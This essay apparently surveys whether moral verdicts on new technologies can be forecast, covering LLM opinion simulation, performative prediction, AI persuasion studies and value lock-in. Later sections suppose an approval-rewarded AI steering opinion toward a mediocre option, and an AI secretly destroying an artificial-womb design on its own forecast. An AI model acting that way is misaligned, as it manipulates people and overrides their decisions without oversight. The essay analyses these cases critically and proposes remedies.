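The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in 2007 that speculative ethics often starts by saying that a technology would create a moral problem if it existed, then discusses the problem as if the technology were going to exist. For instance, some nanotechnology enthusiasts imagined brain implants that would teach people French. Asking whether such implants would be fair to people who can't afford them skips the question of whether anybody can make one. Nordmann worried that these discussions distract from present problems.

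The philosopher Hans Jonas argued decades ago that modern technology affects people so far away and so far in the future that we have a duty to imagine its long-term effects. His argument justifies thinking about distant dangers, but it doesn't help us choose which of the many imaginable ones to study. Brey would narrow them down by having experts judge which devices are feasible and likely to be in demand. Hopster would keep the dangers that are both realistic and very harmful.

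These replies justify preparing for some unlikely futures, but a forecaster still has to account for how likely those futures are. If there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone will invent the implant, and a 50 per cent chance of a major controversy if someone does, the chance of the controversy is 2.5 per cent, though a vivid scenario can easily make it feel much higher.

### The record so far

Researchers have very rarely checked ethics scenarios against later events, and nobody appears to have done so for those by Boenink and her colleagues. A related Dutch project, *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, was meant to test whether researchers could "plausibly predict future moral controversies". The plan was to pair a historical case with speculation about the near future in each of three areas of medicine. But historical cases can't provide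 a fair test if the researchers already know how they ended, and plausible speculation may still be wrong.

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel examined the early pregnancy test, the contraceptive pill and brain death. They argue that existing accounts of how technology changes morality don't fully explain why these technologies were so disruptive, and that people's uncertainty about what is right is part of the explanation. Their study tests the theory behind ethicists' scenarios but doesn't check whether any forecast was accurate.

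An early-1970s survey of artificial intelligence experts is one of the few older forecasts that anyone has revisited. *AI Ethics Throughout the Years* credits it with anticipating disputes about safety, privacy and lost jobs. The survey also raised the question of when a robot may wreck a car to avoid killing an animal, which resembles later debates about self-driving cars. But these successes don't show how many of the survey's other predictions failed.

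A simple benchmark, predicting the same stock objections for every new technology, could easily match ethicists' predictions. Critics of public consultations on nanotechnology complained that the results could have applied to almost anything, and Swierstra and Rip took this as evidence that the arguments recur. If they are right, foreseeing which arguments people will make takes little skill. A useful method would have to pick out the ones that will matter for a particular technology.

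The early literature on IVF shows how hard it is to predict which objections will last. Writers in the 1970s raised risk to the child more often than the status of the embryo, but healthy births eased much of the worry about risk, while the dispute over embryos has continued. How often an objection was raised was therefore a poor guide to whether it would last.

Nanotechnology is an awkward case for these methods, because much of the early work was about it. In 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin warned Congress that public opinion might turn from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with genetically modified food. That year the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a halt to nanoparticle production. Researchers and regulators studied the health risks, but there was no public backlash on the scale of the one against modified food. The critics' arguments were easy to foresee, but many observers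 overestimated how much the public would care. The warnings may also have helped to prevent a backlash.

Recent projects consult the public directly. TechEthos, a European project, wrote scenarios about climate engineering, neurotechnology and digital extended reality, such as virtual worlds. Experts added to the scenarios, followed by citizens in games and workshops. Citizens may raise objections that experts miss, but the project uses their views to write ethical guidelines, not to predict which side will win.

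The scenario about medical experiments allows a better test because it ends in 2030. Researchers could list its predicted controversies and resolutions now, agree on what would count as a success, and score the predictions in 2030. They should compare its score on controversies with that of a list of stock objections, and its score on resolutions with that of a forecast of "no change". If the scenario beat only the list of objections, that would show skill at foreseeing the debate but not the verdict.

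## Can language models forecast opinion on issues nobody has been asked about?

Ethicists take months to write a scenario, so there are few to score. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, can produce thousands of forecasts in an afternoon. Its training text also contains far more moral argument than any ethicist could read.

Researchers have given language models three tasks that are easy to confuse. The easiest is reproducing an existing poll. Predicting how people would answer a question no pollster has asked is harder, and forecasting how they will answer years from now is harder still. Forecasting a verdict on a new option combines the two harder tasks, because nobody has asked about the option yet and the verdict comes later.

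### Personas and direct estimates

The most common way to make a model answer for a population is to use *personas*. A researcher instructs the model to answer as, for example, a 45-year-old conservative woman, repeats this for hundreds of invented people and counts the answers. The researcher can also ask the model what percentage of people would choose each answer. A third method is *fine-tuning*, or training the model further on real survey responses.

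Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the first two methods using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the population into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 combinations of group and question. Asking the model for percentages came closer to the real answers than using personas in 77 per cent of these combinations. The researchers put each question to the personas 20 times for each group, and the model often gave the same answer every time, so it showed too little disagreement within groups such as liberal white women. Asking for percentages was less accurate for conservative groups than for moderate ones.

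Personas may fail partly because companies train their models to act as helpful assistants. Before this training, a *base model* has learned only to continue text. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared three open models before and after assistant training, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 survey. The base models were better at answering as individuals. The assistant models exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, but were generally better at estimating percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, gave the best estimates. On average it put about 14 per cent of people under the wrong answer, compared with 27 per cent for a guess that all four answers were equally common.

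In both studies, the survey results could have been in the models' training text, so some of this accuracy may come from memorization. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using 38 moral questions about family and gender from 32 countries, with results that came out after the tested models' training had ended. Asking the models directly for the spread of answers still worked better than asking them the same question repeatedly. But the survey programme has run rounds on this subject since 1988, so the models may have drawn on earlier answers. The models predicted fairly well how much people would disagree, but not how wrong their own estimates would be, so a forecaster would have trouble telling which estimates to trust.

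Jagelka, Luttmer and Schwartzstein (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. To do this, a model only needs to know which life most people prefer. If 70 per cent of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time, while two random people agree only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

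### Questions missing from the training data

An early study, Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), found a large gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar questions. They trained a system on GSS answers from 1972 to 2021, covering 68,846 people and 3,699 questions. It combined a language model's representation of each question with what it had learned about each respondent and year. Its accuracy was measured by how often it ranked a random person who had agreed with a statement above a random person who had not, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The system scored 0.862 when they hid a question's answers for a whole year, and 0.701 when they hid the question completely.

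Kim and Lee call one part of this test forecasting because the hidden year came after every year in which the training data included the question. The system still scored 0.852, but its training data also included the same people's answers to other questions from the hidden year. To predict a woman's view of same-sex marriage in 2018, for instance, the system could use her views on abortion and premarital sex from the same interview. Shuffling the information about years lowered its score only from 0.857 to 0.849, so it had mostly learned which opinions go together in a person rather than how opinion changes.

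Their language model was tiny by current standards, but larger ones also struggle with unfamiliar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, gave models personas based on 1,500 real respondents. The models came within about four points on approval of Donald Trump, but did badly on most novel questions and missed by an average of more than ten points for subgroups. Even when the researchers gave GPT-5 each person's voting record and opinion of tariffs, it was off by 11.3 points on whether to deport undocumented immigrants or let them become legal residents. The researchers' employer sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this conclusion. The researchers also tested only personas, which is probably the weaker method.

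Models can make their largest errors on the questions that matter most locally. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions and asked them to predict the same person's answers to 14 others. The best model was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing the most common answer and 58 per cent for a statistical method trained on other Taiwanese voters. On whether Taiwan should become independent or unify with China, the models averaged 23 per cent and the statistical method 56, even though the prompt included the overall distribution of answers. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models evasive on sensitive subjects. The models may also have had little text to learn from, since the question has no close Western equivalent.

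Newer models don't necessarily do better. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 47 models answer a survey about work and organisational change as if they were Lithuanian employees. The best model only matched a simple statistical method that copied how often other employees gave each answer and which answers went together. The newest release did worse than an earlier one in five of ten product lines, and clearly better in none. But these models were also answering as individuals, and nobody seems to have compared successive releases on direct estimates of moral opinion.

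### Simulated publics are too consistent

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that simulated Americans hold odd combinations of opinions much less often than real people do. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as in real people's. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model in the study, was the most extreme on every measure, though it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

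This matters especially for a new option, because a model that infers people's opinions from their party has to assume which side each party will take. In Macy's experiments on unfamiliar issues, the side each party took varied from one group to another and depended heavily on who answered first. A simulated public could therefore show a clear party divide on an option when the real parties might just as easily end up with their positions reversed.

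Models also learn mostly from what people are willing to write. If most Saudi husbands privately accept women working but rarely say so, a model trained on their public statements could underestimate support, as the husbands did.

Opinion that is changing quickly is also hard to predict. Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, analysed daily predictions from models during the 2024 American election. All nine versions overestimated how favourably people saw Kamala Harris, typically by 10 to 15 points. Versions with internet access weren't consistently better, even though current polls were online. These models are now old, and the researchers did not try to improve the prompts, so newer systems that search more carefully may avoid the error.

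### Forecasting moral opinion years ahead

*Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) is a preprint by Max Ghenis of PolicyEngine, which builds software for simulating tax and benefit policies. He gave models the wording of an answer from the General Social Survey (GSS) and its past results, then asked what percentage of respondents chose it in a later year. He reports that on historical data the models beat standard methods of extending a trend by a factor of 2.2.

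His most detailed historical test shows a smaller advantage. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct received figures up to 2010 for 16 questions and forecast the 2024 results. It missed by 6.4 points on average, while a forecast of "no change" missed by 9.2, an error 1.44 times as large.

Even this result may partly reflect hindsight. The model's training text ran until September 2021, so it could have included GSS results from 2012 to 2018 and many articles about them. The model could have drawn on those results even though they were left out of the prompt. Only the last three of the 14 years came after the training text ended.

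The model doesn't seem to have simply repeated the figures it had seen. Ghenis gives the 2018 figures for five of the 16 questions. Using those as the forecast for 2024 would have produced an average error of 4.6 points, while the model's was 9.8. But even a vague memory that Americans had come to support legal marijuana would have been enough to predict the direction of change on that question. Opinion moved on 15 of the 16 questions, and the model got the direction right on 14. A forecaster who assumed that the answer Ghenis labels liberal would always gain support would have been right on 13.

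Ghenis's second test is cleaner because the answers could not have been in GPT-4o's training text. The model's training ended in October 2023, and interviewing for the next GSS began in April 2024. The prompt asked the model to forecast as if it were 2021 and gave it six figures for the share of Americans who thought same-sex relations "not wrong at all", ending with 62 per cent in 2021. The model forecast 69 per cent for 2024, with a 90 per cent range of 66 to 72. The actual figure was 55. A straight line through the last two figures would have given 67, and assuming no change from 2021 would have halved the model's error. On marijuana, the only other question in this test, the model forecast 73 per cent support for legalisation and the survey found about 68.

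Two questions are too few to measure forecasting skill. By October 2023 the GSS had published its 2022 result, 61 per cent, so the training text could have included evidence that the long rise had stopped. But the model was told to answer as a social scientist in 2021, which may have kept it from using that evidence.

The model was also overconfident on other questions. Ghenis asked it for a range on each of 17 questions, with an 80 per cent chance of containing the 2024 result, but only 59 per cent of the ranges did. He then widened the ranges for his long-term forecasts, which put the upper limit for support for legal marijuana in 2050 at 103 per cent.

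### Did acceptance of same-sex relations really fall?

After 2018 the survey switched from home interviews to mostly online answers. This makes the reversal harder to interpret, because people may be more willing to admit disapproval online. The drop from 57 per cent in 2018 to 55 per cent in 2024 may therefore not reflect any change in opinion.

The new method doesn't explain the fall from 61 per cent in 2022 to 55 in 2024 nearly as well. According to Ghenis, people answered mainly online in both years. If about 2,000 people answered the question each time, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about four points. And if answering online made people more candid, acceptance should have dropped in 2021, when the survey first went online, but it rose.

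Judging by Gallup's polls, acceptance of same-sex relationships very probably did decline, though the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Gallup kept interviewing Americans by telephone, and the share who called gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 in 2023, then stayed there for the next two years. Support for legal same-sex marriage fell less, from 71 per cent in 2023 to 68 in 2025.

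Acceptance fell in every age group in the GSS between 2021 and 2024. Among people under 30, it fell from 79 to 69 per cent. A forecaster who expected acceptance to grow as younger Americans replaced older ones would have been wrong about the young. Support for abortion on request kept rising over the same period, from 56 to 60 per cent, so the public didn't become more conservative on every issue.

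Ghenis suggests treating the fall as a short-term fluctuation and expects the long trend towards acceptance to resume. He may be right, since acceptance is still far above its level in the 1990s. But if forecasters can dismiss every reversal as noise, no result can count against their forecasts. GPT-4o's long-term forecast provides a test, because it puts acceptance at 66 per cent in 2030, with an 80 per cent range of 57 to 75. If the GSS finds 55 per cent again that year, the upward trend will have failed to hold for most of a decade.

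### Models that stop at a past date

To test forecasts of moral change over decades without waiting decades, researchers need models whose training text ends in the past, because telling a model to pretend that it is 1977 isn't enough. Finance researchers have trained small models on text up to each successive year since 1999 to test share price forecasts without hindsight. In late 2025 a Zurich-based group announced models trained from scratch on text up to 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Nobody appears to have used such models to forecast verdicts on later inventions.

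ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues published in 2024, covers moral change over a much longer period. They used texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to build models representing each century's values. In one task, a system has to predict the next step from how these models' values changed over several centuries. The task is useful for comparing methods, but it has two problems as a test of forecasting. The researchers started from modern models and trained them further on old texts, so traces of modern values may remain. The system also predicts another model's answers, which are only as good a record of medieval opinion as the surviving books.

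General forecasting gives more reason for optimism. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. In October 2025 the best model had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for a group of exceptionally accurate human forecasters. The Institute extrapolated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. But most such questions resolve within months and concern familiar kinds of events, such as elections and prices. Skill at these may not carry over to predicting opinion on an option that people haven't yet argued about.

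### A decisive test

Researchers could train a capable model only on text from before 1978, describe IVF to it in neutral terms, and ask for the probability that most Americans would accept the procedure in 1988 and 2003, that the law would permit it, and that clinics would offer it routinely. They would do the same for a large sample of other options that appeared after 1977. The sample would have to include inventions that disappeared, because otherwise asking about an option would suggest that it had succeeded. As with forecasts from early repugnance, the model's forecasts would have to be more accurate than those made by using the average rate of acceptance or by assuming that first reactions persist.

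The same model could help separate the influence of values from that of chance events. Researchers could have it forecast acceptance of IVF from three prompts, one with no information about the first baby, one saying she was healthy and one saying she was gravely ill. If the forecasts were 60, 90 and 20 per cent respectively, the model would be treating the verdict as dependent on a fact that no survey of values could reveal. If all three were close to 90, it would be treating the values of 1977 as decisive. Either result would be worth taking seriously only if the model's forecasts had proved accurate across the whole sample.

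Several things could spoil the test. Digital copies of old books often carry later introductions, and even one that mentions Louise Brown would reveal the answer to the model. Researchers write the descriptions with hindsight and may stress the features that turned out to matter. Much less text exists from before 1978 than from the internet age, so the model might fail only because it is weak. A cutoff of 1913 would make the shortage worse. Researchers would also have to check the first two decades of forecasts against law and practice, because regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s.

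Researchers could avoid leaks entirely by having today's best models forecast opinion now on options that hardly anyone has heard of, then scoring the forecasts in 2036 and 2051. They would have to keep the forecasts sealed until then so they don't influence the outcome.

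## What happens when the forecaster also influences the verdict?

A published forecast can change how people behave, and so change whether it comes true. Social scientists call this *reflexivity*. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, doesn't change its orbit. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Whoever started the rumour could then cite the failure as proof. Similarly, if someone in 1978 had frightened clinics into closing by announcing that the public would never accept IVF, they might have seemed a good forecaster.

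Merton notes that a prophecy can also make itself false, as when supporters of a proposal hear that it is sure to pass and don't bother to vote. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues distinguish two effects polls can have: a bandwagon effect, in which voters move to the leading party, and an underdog effect, in which they move to the trailing one. In a study of 22,557 French elections described by UCLA Anderson Review, public rankings of the candidates encouraged both tactical voting and a bandwagon effect.

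### Forecasts that stay true after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because people react to forecasts, a problem known as reflexivity (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). If a forecaster adjusts her forecast to allow for their reaction, they react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can still be correct after people react to it.

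Let $f$ be the published forecast of support for a new option, as a share from 0 to 1, and let $R(f)$ be the support that results. The forecast comes true if $R(f)=f$. Actual support can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. So if $R$ is continuous, meaning that support never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, at least one forecast from 0 to 1 would come true if published.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people would support the option if nobody published a forecast, and that otherwise

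$$R(f)=0.3+0.4f.$$

If the forecaster publishes 40 per cent, support will be 46 per cent. If she publishes 46, support will be 48.4. Only a forecast of 50 per cent comes true. Each correction reduces the error to four tenths of its previous size, so Morgenstern's endless adjustments converge quickly on 50 per cent.

People may instead respond most strongly to a forecast when the result looks close, because that is when they most want to know which side will win. One such response is

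$$R(f)=0.1+0.8\,(3f^2-2f^3).$$

Now forecasts of about 15, 50 and 85 per cent support would each come true if published. If the forecaster publishes 60, support will be 62, and if she keeps revising her forecast to match, she will reach about 85. If she starts at 40, the same process will take her to about 15. Accuracy gives her no reason to announce 85 rather than 15, but her announcement could decide whether the society accepts the option, because present values don't settle the verdict.

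The proofs also assume that she knows $R$. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe her, so she may never find the correct forecast even if one exists. If everyone fully believes her and does what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, she can make a correct public forecast even where no correct private one was possible, but she would then be choosing the outcome. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in some otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

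### Why the most accurate forecast may not be an honest one

Machine-learning systems have the same problem when their predictions affect the data that engineers later use to retrain them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as *performatively stable* if, once people have reacted to it, no other model would fit the resulting data better. A model is *performatively optimal* if switching to another model would not reduce the error once people had reacted to the new model.

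Their example of a biased coin, restated here as a case about opinion, shows how the two differ. Half the population leans towards a new option and half leans against it. If the forecaster gave everyone a 50 per cent chance of approving, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would approve. Each 10-point rise or fall in her forecast for a group moves that group's actual approval 2 points in the same direction.

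| | Forecast for the two groups | Actual approval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The stable forecast is exactly right about each group. The optimal forecast is off by almost 7 points, but its error for individuals is slightly smaller because it drives the groups further apart, which makes each person easier to predict. Training an AI only to minimise its error after people react would reward it for exaggerating a division and thereby deepening it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning* what people are already like.

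Engineers usually retrain a model on new data, which can lead only to a stable model, not necessarily an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, $\gamma$ how sharply the penalty for error curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of that penalty can change. For a forecast of one number scored by squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. The first example above meets this condition because the outcome moves by 0.4 points, but the second fails it because the outcome moves by 1.2 points near 50 per cent.

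When people react even more sharply, retraining may never settle on a stable forecast. Suppose opponents of a ban relax and lose whenever the published chance of a ban is below 50 per cent, and otherwise organise and win. A forecaster who changes her forecast to match the latest vote will alternate between 0 and 100 per cent and be wrong every time.

Even when retraining settles on a forecast, the forecaster learns little about the alternatives. If she announces 15 per cent support and then observes 15 per cent, she will have no reason to think from her data that a forecast of 85 per cent would also have come true.

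### A forecaster that creates the option

An AI that acted on its forecasts of people's verdicts would have far more influence than a pollster. It might invent the option, choose its form, decide when to offer it, and explain it to everyone who asked. For example, if it had predicted that Americans would accept paying kidney donors, it could help its prediction come true by proposing that the payment come from a public agency rather than from the patient. More people supported that arrangement in the survey by Elias and colleagues.

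Some of this influence is innocent, because people can't judge an option without hearing about it, and any explanation has to start with some fact. The influence becomes steering when the AI chooses an action *because* of how it will change people's judgment. Suppose engineers reward an AI for whatever people eventually approve of, and it can offer either an excellent treatment that is hard to develop or a mediocre one that is easy. It might earn the most reward by offering the mediocre one and persuading people to like it. They would sincerely approve, so the results of a later survey would look like success. A better test is whether the AI would have given the same explanation if its reward hadn't depended on people's reaction.

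### How far AI can move opinion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved them about 14 points towards the view it defended. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, moved them about 8 points, and ordinary people about 5.

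The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so an AI required to tell the truth would be less dangerous in some ways but could still steer people by choosing which true things to tell them.

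Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation would therefore gain a lot for an AI rewarded for immediate approval, but little for one rewarded for approval a year later, unless it kept talking to people. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Even a brief shift could matter, though, if a referendum took place while it lasted and the resulting law was hard to repeal. And because one system can talk to millions of people, its influence could push them all the same way instead of cancelling out.

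People may be easier to influence on a new option than on these familiar policies. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue.

AI can also change people's views without arguing with them. In the two experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons while an AI assistant suggested how to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Scientific American reports that most didn't notice the change, and that warning them about the bias made no difference. The interaction logs and interviews behind *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggest that this happened because people stopped searching their memories for ideas and evaluated the AI's instead. People writing about a new option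 would have few ideas of their own to recall.

This influence also contaminates the evidence a forecaster would use. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults had AI write paragraphs expressing their political opinions and could edit them until they were satisfied, but they changed only 23 per cent of them. A model that learned public opinion from such writing would partly be learning what other models had written. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises a similar worry about moral advice, since a chatbot that picks up its users' moral leanings may then reinforce them.

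In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military decisions, a robot's advice shifted participants' moral choices about as effectively as a person's did, but participants often returned to their first preferences when they heard different advice. A society with several competing AI advisers might therefore be harder to steer than one with a single adviser, as long as the advisers didn't all share the same bias.

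### Three proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to hide the forecast. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to do this for systems that only answer questions. A random device occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and the system earns a reward only in those cases, based on the erased answer's accuracy. It therefore gains nothing by choosing an answer that influences people. But the system is predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the first example above, it would forecast 40 per cent, and publishing that forecast would produce 46. Secrecy also helps little once an AI acts on its forecast, because people will react to the action. And engineers can't train a system on thousands of erased forecasts of moral verdicts if each takes 30 years to check.

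A second approach is to reward the AI according to what people would have judged without its influence. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt developed a method for this in 2022. The designer marks something, such as a user's opinions, as delicate and calculates the reward as if it had developed naturally, so the AI has no incentive to change it. The AI may still change opinions by accident. The designer also needs a model of how opinions would have developed naturally, which is hardest to build for an option that wouldn't exist without the AI. There may not even be a fact about how a society would have judged an option it never encountered.

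Designers could instead penalise an AI for changing people's preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues tried this in 2022 with simulated users of a recommendation system. They estimated in advance how each policy for choosing content would change users' preferences, and penalised policies whose effects departed from the changes they considered safe. But it is hard to decide which changes are safe. In 1978, a strict penalty would have discouraged an AI from telling people that the first IVF baby was healthy, because the news was likely to change their minds about IVF. This would have preserved their first reactions, including any that rested on mistakes. If the designers exempted true information, the AI could still influence people by choosing which truths to tell them.

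Each remedy would reduce the incentive to steer but leave the influence itself in place. Outsiders would also need to check that companies were using the remedies. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that people outside the major AI providers can see little of how those companies configure their systems or how often they change the settings.

### Could AI make an early verdict permanent?

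Societies have usually been able to revisit a verdict because the people who enforced it died, their successors read the rules differently, and wars or inventions upset the old order. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. A government could store exact copies of an AI that understood and shared its founders' aims, use them to enforce the rules, and compare later versions with the originals to detect drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same aims for millions of years if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

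In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks that lasting path dependence of this sort is likely to arise soon, because people will gain more control over the future and face fewer disruptions. On this view, a scandal or a persuasive chatbot that affected opinion for a year could determine the verdict permanently if the society fixed its rules that year. Page's theorem that a society's starting point stops mattering in the long run would no longer apply, because it assumes that the society can always move from one condition to another.

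Critics can question almost every step. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The Scope of Longtermism* that the effects of most actions fade quickly, and that there is little good evidence of very persistent ones. But his argument concerns human history, and Finnveden and his colleagues claim that AI would break with it. A more direct objection is that nobody yet knows how to give an AI a precise and lasting set of aims. Even a perfectly loyal AI would have to apply its founders' rules to cases they never imagined, and preserving the exact wording of those rules might not settle what they require. Rival states might also refuse to accept a common enforcer, or overthrow it.

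The argument would matter even if AI helped to entrench a verdict for only two centuries rather than millions of years, because the verdict would still outlast everyone who had a say in it. MacAskill believes that committing to a particular vision of the future today would be a great mistake, and he lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. For instance, a law on a new option could expire after ten years unless parliament renewed it. Such an expiry clause would be stronger than the review clause in the Dutch Embryo Act, which left the ban in place when parliament did nothing. But it would protect a society's ability to change its mind only if the AI advising parliament hadn't already shaped what members of parliament wanted.

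## Is there a fact about what people would have concluded if they never deliberate?

An expiry clause helps only if people eventually hold the debate, and an AI that acted on its own prediction of their verdict might prevent it. Suppose an AI works out how to build an artificial womb that could carry a baby from fertilisation to birth. (In 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept fetal lambs alive in fluid-filled bags for up to four weeks, but nobody can yet grow a human baby this way.) The AI predicts that Britons would reject the device after years of careful debate, so it destroys the design and tells nobody. Britons then never have that debate, so no vote or survey will ever show whether the prediction was right.

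The forecast about artificial wombs can never be checked, whereas a forecast of next year's election can be checked after the vote. If there is no fact about what Britons would have concluded, the prediction had nothing to match, and the AI can't defend its decision by saying that it followed their verdict.

### A coin that nobody tosses

Philosophers call a claim about what would happen under some condition a *counterfactual*. A standard example is a fair coin that nobody ever tosses. If a toss would be truly random, is it true that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails?

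On the usual account, which *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* criticises, a counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in all the possible worlds that meet the condition and are otherwise most like ours. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who developed this account, disagreed about ties. If a coin was never tossed, a world where it is tossed and lands heads is as much like ours as one where it lands tails. Lewis counted both worlds, so on his view "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. Stalnaker held that "it would have landed heads or it would have landed tails" is true, though it may be indeterminate which. As Todd, Rabern and Schwarz explain in *Illusions of Commutativity*, he counted a claim as true if it holds however one breaks the ties, and the whole sentence does, while each half holds only if the tie is broken in its favour.

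According to *Talking about worlds*, Lewis conceded that his view seems contradictory, because it denies both that Bizet would have been Italian if he and Verdi had been compatriots and that he would not have been. Todd and colleagues think that ordinary speech is misleading here. Someone who asks whether Sam wants to leave and hears "no" will assume that he wants to stay, though he may not care. Similarly, people who hear that Britons would not have approved of artificial wombs will assume that Britons would have rejected them, though there may be no fact about what they would have concluded.

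Todd and colleagues also imagine 100 identical coins that nobody tosses. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, some would presumably have landed heads and others tails, though nothing about the coins or the rest of the world could explain the difference.

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that even a very high chance of heads doesn't make it true that a coin would land heads. Suppose the chance is 999,999 in a million, and we accept that whatever is that likely would happen. Then in a series of 100 million tosses, each toss would land heads. But the chance of getting heads every time is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same rule at least one toss would land tails. Hájek rejects the rule because it leads to this contradiction. He concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false, including "if I jumped, I would come down", because quantum physics allows a minute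 chance that he wouldn't. He thinks people can still reasonably say such things. Leitgeb (2012) has a less strict theory, on which a counterfactual can be true despite a few exceptions.

If a British debate about artificial wombs could easily have gone either way, the AI can't truthfully say that Britons would have rejected them, whichever of these theories is right. The theories differ more over a debate that would almost certainly have ended in rejection. Hájek's argument also gives a practical reason for an AI not to treat every likely verdict as the actual one. If it is 90 per cent sure of its prediction on each of 20 unrelated options, the chance that all 20 predictions are right is about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰).

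### What Saul would have done at Keilah

Catholic theologians had a similar dispute in the late sixteenth century. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that God knows what every free person would do in every possible situation, including those that never arise. He called this *middle knowledge*, and Dominican theologians rejected it. One of the Jesuits' examples came from the First Book of Samuel. David, hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah, asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand him over. God says yes to both, but David leaves and neither happens.

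Adams (1973), in *Middle Knowledge*, objects that he can't understand how a claim about what Saul would freely have done could be true, since Saul never had to make the choice. If Saul's character and circumstances had made a siege inevitable, they would make the claim true, but then Saul would not have been free in the Jesuits' sense. If they only inclined him towards a siege, he might have acted out of character, so they would not make the claim true. In *Middle knowledge and the problem of evil* (1977), Adams allows that Saul's character could support the weaker claim that he would *probably* have besieged the town, which was all David needed to know.

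Otte (1987), in *A defense of middle knowledge*, replies that Adams hasn't shown such claims to be necessarily false. Other defenders point out that a prediction about someone's free choice tomorrow can be true even though nothing yet grounds it. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, answers that this comparison overlooks significant differences. One is that the choice will be made tomorrow, and it will make the prediction true or false.

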